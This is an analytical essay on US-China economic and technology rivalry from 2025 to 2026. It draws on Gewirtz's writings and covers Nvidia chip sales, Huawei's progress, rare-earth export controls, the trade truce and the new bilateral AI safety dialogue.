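One of the clearest cases in which Beijing had to weigh growth against security began in July 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had weakened the chip to comply with American controls, but Washington had still blocked it that April. Chinese regulators questioned the security of Nvidia's products and investigated the company under antitrust law. In September China's internet regulator ordered leading technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. The firms evidently wanted the chips, since they had already ordered them.

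All three of Gewirtz's dimensions bear on this decision. Nvidia's chips offered growth, because they would have let Chinese AI companies train and run models more cheaply. They carried a risk, because Washington had just shown that it could stop the sales and might do so again after the companies had built their systems around the chips. They also gave both sides leverage. The more Chinese companies relied on Nvidia, the stronger a US threat to cut them off would be. Nvidia also wanted access to the Chinese market, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Washington for months to permit more sales. By turning the chips away, Beijing reduced its exposure and left more customers for Huawei.

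Beijing gave up access to foreign technology that it could have had. This went further than the policy Gewirtz had described in 2020, which was to keep that access for as long as possible.

Beijing did not do so consistently. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and his administration eased the licensing rules in January 2026. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200, according to a Reuters story carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing must have let at least some of these purchases through. Perhaps it refuses foreign chips when domestic ones are nearly good enough and accepts them when their advantage is too large to give up. It may also have held back purchases in 2025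 to bargain for a better chip than the H20.

In November Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, which Washington had allowed it to sell since January. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Whoever was responsible for it, a Chinese official who had argued against relying on these sales could feel vindicated.

### Whether the controls slow China down

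Huang argued for years that the controls would give the Chinese market to Nvidia's competitors. In April 2026 he said on a podcast that giving up that market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Huawei's sales support him. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, says its AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). A year earlier, he told a Huawei conference that the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Xu has an interest in presenting the sanctions as a failure, but the journalist Iris Deng sees the same trend. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026), she expected the two Chinese companies to dominate the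 country's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated.

The strongest evidence on the other side is how far Chinese chips lag behind American ones. Based on Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind through 2030 in both chip performance and total computing power. Chinese memory production is growing fast, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Fishman and Gewirtz report that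 the Chinese company DeepSeek already had to delay a model in 2025 because it lacked chips.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market is weak evidence of technical progress, since the company won it while American controls and Chinese orders held back its main competitor. But the sales pay for research and give engineers a reason to fix Chinese chip software, which was buggy and poorly documented when Epoch assessed it in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The controls have therefore probably made Chinese chips better than they would otherwise be, while leaving China with much less computing power than it could have bought. Until 2030, the lost computing power looks far more significant than the improvement in chips. After that, much depends on whether China can build its own advanced lithography machines.

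Huang's argument also assumes that Chinese companies would keep buying from Nvidia if Washington let them. In 2025, when Washington was willing to allow sales, Beijing told the companies not to buy. Xi began trying to replace foreign technology well before the export controls, and lifting them would not by itself give him a reason to stop.

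## China's use of leverage and Gewirtz's advice to Washington

Self-reliance limits the harm that other countries can do to China. Xi has also increased China's ability to harm them. Gewirtz ranked this aim second in 2020, well behind resilience, but by 2025 China's leverage had become the decisive part of its trade conflict with the United States.

### Coercion at low cost

The 2020 essay describes Chinese economic coercion as "bullying but cost-minimizing" and mostly confined to matters the party considers core national interests, such as territorial claims. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defense system, China used its huge domestic market to punish the country, which cost the Korean economy about $15.6 billion. In 2019 China punished the National Basketball Association after the Houston Rockets' manager tweeted in support of protesters in Hong Kong.

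In both cases China acted as a customer. A government that restricts its country's purchases can choose things that its people can buy elsewhere or do without, so it loses little by applying this kind of pressure. However, Gewirtz gives no figure for China's own losses. He also does not discuss whether South Korea changed its policy, and the $15.6 billion figure measures only damage, so it does not show whether the pressure succeeded.

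Gewirtz thought China's means of coercion and its willingness to use them were both growing. Beijing had created an "unreliable entity list" to punish foreign companies that acted against its interests, and within a year it had targeted or threatened Canada, Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Germany. He also thought China's leaders might have misjudged the consequences. Other governments learned from each incident that depending on China was risky, and in the United States both the left and the right gained a lasting reason to reduce that dependence. Even when coercion worked, it might leave China with less leverage the next time. Gewirtz did not measure how far other countries had moved away from China by 2020, so this was more a prediction than a finding.

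### From tariffs to minerals in 2025

In April 2025 Trump briefly raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, which his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called "the equivalent of an embargo". As Fishman and Gewirtz explain, the reasoning was that the United States could tax far more goods than China could tax in return, because it had bought nearly $300 billion more from China in 2024 than it had sold there. But the tariffs failed. They also hurt Americans, as the stock market plunged and fears of a recession grew, and the administration soon dropped them. China's exports to the United States fell steeply in the following months, but China found new markets for over 80 percent of the goods it had previously sold there, and its total exports grew.

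China answered with export controls on certain rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. It has a near-monopoly on these minerals and magnets. Exporters now needed a license, and foreign factories soon ran short. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the company had to shut down factories and was living "hand-to-mouth".

During the first trade war, Renmin University professor Jin Canrong included rare earths in a list of China's sources of leverage, but he thought American companies' sales in China were a stronger source. In 2025 rare earths were more effective because buyers could not do without them, just as ZTE could not do without the parts it was banned from buying.

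In October China greatly widened the controls and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff, then admitted it was "not sustainable". On October 30 he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce. China paused its new mineral controls, and the United States suspended measures against China's maritime industry and a rule extending American export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists both American measures among those Washington later kept on hold. China's mineral controls had helped it obtain a pause in American technology controls, which its tariffs on American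 goods had not done.

### What became of the truce

The truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and after the second meeting the two governments extended the truce by only two months, to January 10, 2027. Bessent said the extension would give them more time to negotiate. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported on the day the original truce ran out that the two governments had proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but had not finalized them.

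A separate Chinese export ban covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which are "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, including in chips and weapons. China suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension into late January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A ban on selling these materials to the American military has remained in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

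| Chinese measure against the United States | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mineral and technology controls of October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Additional 24 percent tariff | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Measures against 27 listed American firms | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
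| Additional 10 percent tariff | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |

The suspensions have not restored trade to its earlier level. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, for the third time that year, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said that the Chinese had learned to fulfill their promises "step by step". By making concessions gradually, they keep some to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

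Analysts disagree about who benefits. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks that the United States has gained nothing strategically, while China has gained on Taiwan and on access to technology. Another analyst, Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China, considers the calm itself an achievement, given the recent American midterm elections and the scandal that had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a further extension is likely to come up. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that a new bilateral Board of Trade first met by video on November 13, so the two governments at least have a regular place to bargain.

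### Did Beijing gain the upper hand?

Three weeks after the Busan meeting, Fishman and Gewirtz argued that China had come out ahead. It had only postponed its mineral controls, so it could bring them back whenever it disliked an American decision. They feared Beijing would use this threat as a veto over policies Washington had long pursued, such as supporting Taiwan or penalizing China for helping Russia in the war in Ukraine. They wrote that even in the best case, the United States would probably need three to five years to break the mineral chokepoint. They welcomed government investments in two American rare-earth firms, MP Materials and Vulcan Elements, and minerals agreements with Australia and Southeast Asian countries, but only as a start.

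They also listed chips, design software and, above all, the dollar as things the United States could still withhold. By their estimate, China settles about two-thirds of its foreign trade in dollars. Freymann and Heng found that China was already using the yuan more than the dollar by mid-2023, so the two estimates presumably count different transactions. Despite Chinese fears of a "financial war", Washington has never put full blocking sanctions, which would cut a company off from the dollar entirely, on a major Chinese firm. Fishman and Gewirtz name the surveillance company Hikvision as a perennial candidate for such sanctions.

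By late November 2026, the threatened veto had not materialized, at least on chips. China's leverage over minerals did not stop Washington from tightening its most important technology controls with a rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing had vowed to retaliate against such curbs, but five days later it extended the suspension of its gallium ban. It may have been waiting for the January deadlines, or it may have decided that the truce was worth more than the computing power it stood to lose.

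### Political will

In a May 2026 podcast interview, published by Schneider and Chow (2026) as *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago*, Gewirtz offered an explanation for the United States' weak position in 2025 despite its hold on chips, software and the dollar. He said a chokepoint is not worth much to a government that can't find the political will to use it and keep using it. He cited Trump's tariffs as an example and thought the relaxation of some chip controls might become another.

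Gewirtz traces Xi's version of this idea to Mao, who called the atom bomb a paper tiger and said that the people's will and cohesion decide a war more than one or two weapons do. Gewirtz considers this literally wrong about nuclear weapons and notes that Mao was working hard to build a bomb at the time. But he thinks Mao was right that a capability matters only if a country can bring itself to use it. Gewirtz worries most about American polarization, because neither party has managed the long economic mobilization that he believes competition with China requires.

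Will is hard to test as an explanation, because observers can always conclude afterward that whoever backed down had too little of it. Part of what happened in 2025 has a simpler cause. The 145 percent tariffs hurt American importers and investors immediately, whereas withholding a small quantity of minerals cost China relatively little in lost sales. Gewirtz had described this kind of inexpensive coercion in 2020, but China now had a much more effective instrument. A government needs less will to use a weapon that doesn't hurt its own people. The same reasoning may explain why Washington has been slow to impose dollar sanctions on large Chinese companies, since these would also hurt the banks and allies that do business with them.

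Gewirtz called the May summit a "stalemate summit", in which the two countries lowered tensions but kept competing. He objected to how the United States was using the calm, not to the calm itself, and said that escalation is a tool rather than a measure of success. The war with Iran had alienated partners and used up munitions, and the Trump administration had fallen out with Anthropic, which he said had the world's best AI models at the time. When his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that the Anthropic dispute might be a blip, Gewirtz replied that Chinese officials might overrate such disputes, just as Americans do, and brief Xi accordingly. At the end of 2025, China's minister of state security had published an essay describing American democracy as "mutating" and the American economy as "decaying".

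The chip rule of November 2026 complicates Gewirtz's argument, because it shows that Washington could still act during a truce. However, the administration began closing the loopholes in its chip controls after the scandal over Huang, a Trump ally. Gewirtz had in mind a sustained effort rather than a policy that depends on such an event.

### His advice from 2019 to 2025

Gewirtz has always put investment at home first. In *China's Long March to Technological Supremacy*, he called the Trump administration's attempts to cut science budgets self-defeating and asked for more research funding and better education, infrastructure and immigration policy. He wanted wider scrutiny of Chinese investments and of research labs that companies from one country ran in the other, such as Baidu's AI lab in Silicon Valley and Google's in Beijing. He also urged Washington to begin talks with China as soon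 as possible on common rules for emerging technologies, as it had with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He proposed a new National Emerging Technology Council to bring technical experts into these decisions, and he warned against treating all science as a zero-sum contest.

The June 2020 essay addressed two camps in Washington, one that wanted to disentangle the American economy from China's as far as possible and another that wanted to keep the ties in order to keep the leverage. Gewirtz sided with neither. He recommended a sustainable balance somewhere "between total openness and total closure", but did not say how open or closed particular industries should be.

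Gewirtz was more specific that autumn in *China Thinks America Is Losing*. He advised the United States to leave supply chains entirely where dependence on China was unacceptable, as with critical medical supplies, and to diversify where the danger was smaller. Elsewhere it should keep trading and exchanging people and ideas. It should also use economic leverage jointly with allies, for example against firms that steal intellectual property, and negotiate red lines with Beijing over cyberwar and the South China Sea. This amounted to de-risking, or reducing dependence only in areas judged dangerous.

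Chinese leaders believed that the United States was in irreversible decline and was therefore lashing out at a rising China. Gewirtz based his proposals on the view that friendly assurances would not change their minds but an American revival might. He also argued, as in his Politico article, that pressure alone had backfired. A well-connected Chinese economist told Gewirtz that he and many colleagues had at first welcomed the trade war because they expected it to revive market reform, but Xi had instead strengthened state-owned companies.

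By 2025 the advice was tougher. Fishman and Gewirtz wanted faster de-risking, especially in minerals, but wrote that "De-risking alone is not enough." They said Washington also had to prepare credible threats against China's vulnerabilities, so that Beijing would hesitate before using its minerals as leverage again. The advice still included cooperating with allies and investing at home, but no longer included seeking common rules. Events since the earlier advice most likely explain the change. Threats deter only if the other side believes them, and China had seen the United States retreat twice in 2025.

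The article presents the Biden administration's policy as the model. Biden had invested in domestic industry, put tariffs on selected goods such as electric cars, and restricted exports of the riskiest items, including advanced chips. Fishman and Gewirtz say that this was working because the economy could bear it, many allies supported it and it did not cause rapid escalation. Gewirtz helped run that policy, but the reasons he and Fishman give can be checked against events, which support them only in part. China imposed its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in 2024, when Biden was still president. If, in late 2025, the United States still needed three to five years to replace Chinese minerals, the gradual approach had also left the country's most dangerous dependence largely intact. In the policy's favor, nothing under Biden came close to the factory stoppages of 2025.

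CSIS has raised a broader objection, that controls provoke matching controls. The 2024 ban fits this pattern, as does China's October 2025 regime, which Gewirtz himself describes as global. His earlier work supports the reply that China was already building its coercive tools before the United States restricted chip exports to the whole country in 2022. American restraint might have slowed this, but it would probably not have prevented it. The objection is still a good reason to secure replacement supplies before imposing a new control, since retaliation does the most harm to a country without them.

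### The leverage dilemma

In 2020 Gewirtz warned that American leverage would diminish as China's indigenization and diversification succeeded. If Washington cuts off an important technology, it hurts China now but gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes. Continued sales weaken that incentive, but the threat to stop them loses force if nobody expects Washington to carry it out.

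In 2025 Fishman and Gewirtz cited the 2018 ZTE ban as proof of how well American chokepoints work, since it made Xi appeal to Trump for a reprieve. They did not mention the longer-term harm Gewirtz had described in 2020, when he wrote about disillusionment with American suppliers. Threatening a cutoff without imposing it avoids some of that disillusionment, which may be why Fishman and Gewirtz emphasize deterrence, but a credible threat would also give China a reason to prepare for a cutoff.

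China faces the same dilemma. Its mineral controls gave the US government and American companies an urgent reason to pay for domestic rare-earth mining, just as the ZTE ban gave Beijing and Chinese companies an urgent reason to pay for domestic chips. Mineral leverage may also fade sooner than leverage over chips. Fishman and Gewirtz's three-to-five-year period would end between late 2028 and late 2030, while Epoch AI does not expect China to have domestically made lithography machines of the most advanced kind until after 2030. This difference in timing would favor the United States in the long run and give Beijing a reason to obtain concessions soon.

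This forecast depends on Americans continuing to pay for mines and magnet factories while cheaper Chinese supplies are available. A long truce could make them less willing to do so, because buyers have less reason to pay extra once shipments resume. Three to five years is also the best case. If Congress or investors lose interest, China's advantage could outlast the American one.

### Talks on AI

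The two governments have meanwhile begun to discuss AI, one of the emerging technologies Gewirtz had in mind in 2019. They agreed on new AI safety talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News). During the visit, the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

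The White House calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. Otherwise the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. On November 10 Bessent said that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, and that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump nine days later that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It is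 unclear whether the November exchange took place.

There is no evidence that Gewirtz's 2019 proposal led to this dialogue. Bessent said that Trump had ordered it, and Schneider and Chow suggest that Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos model may have done more to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda than two years of diplomacy under Biden. Gewirtz wanted common rules, but the two governments have so far promised only to exchange views and report incidents. They have kept these talks separate from the dispute over chips, which continued on the day Xi spoke of human control. Even some supporters of the dialogue see it partly as a form of competition. Former American officials told Chow that it could give Washington valuable insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities.
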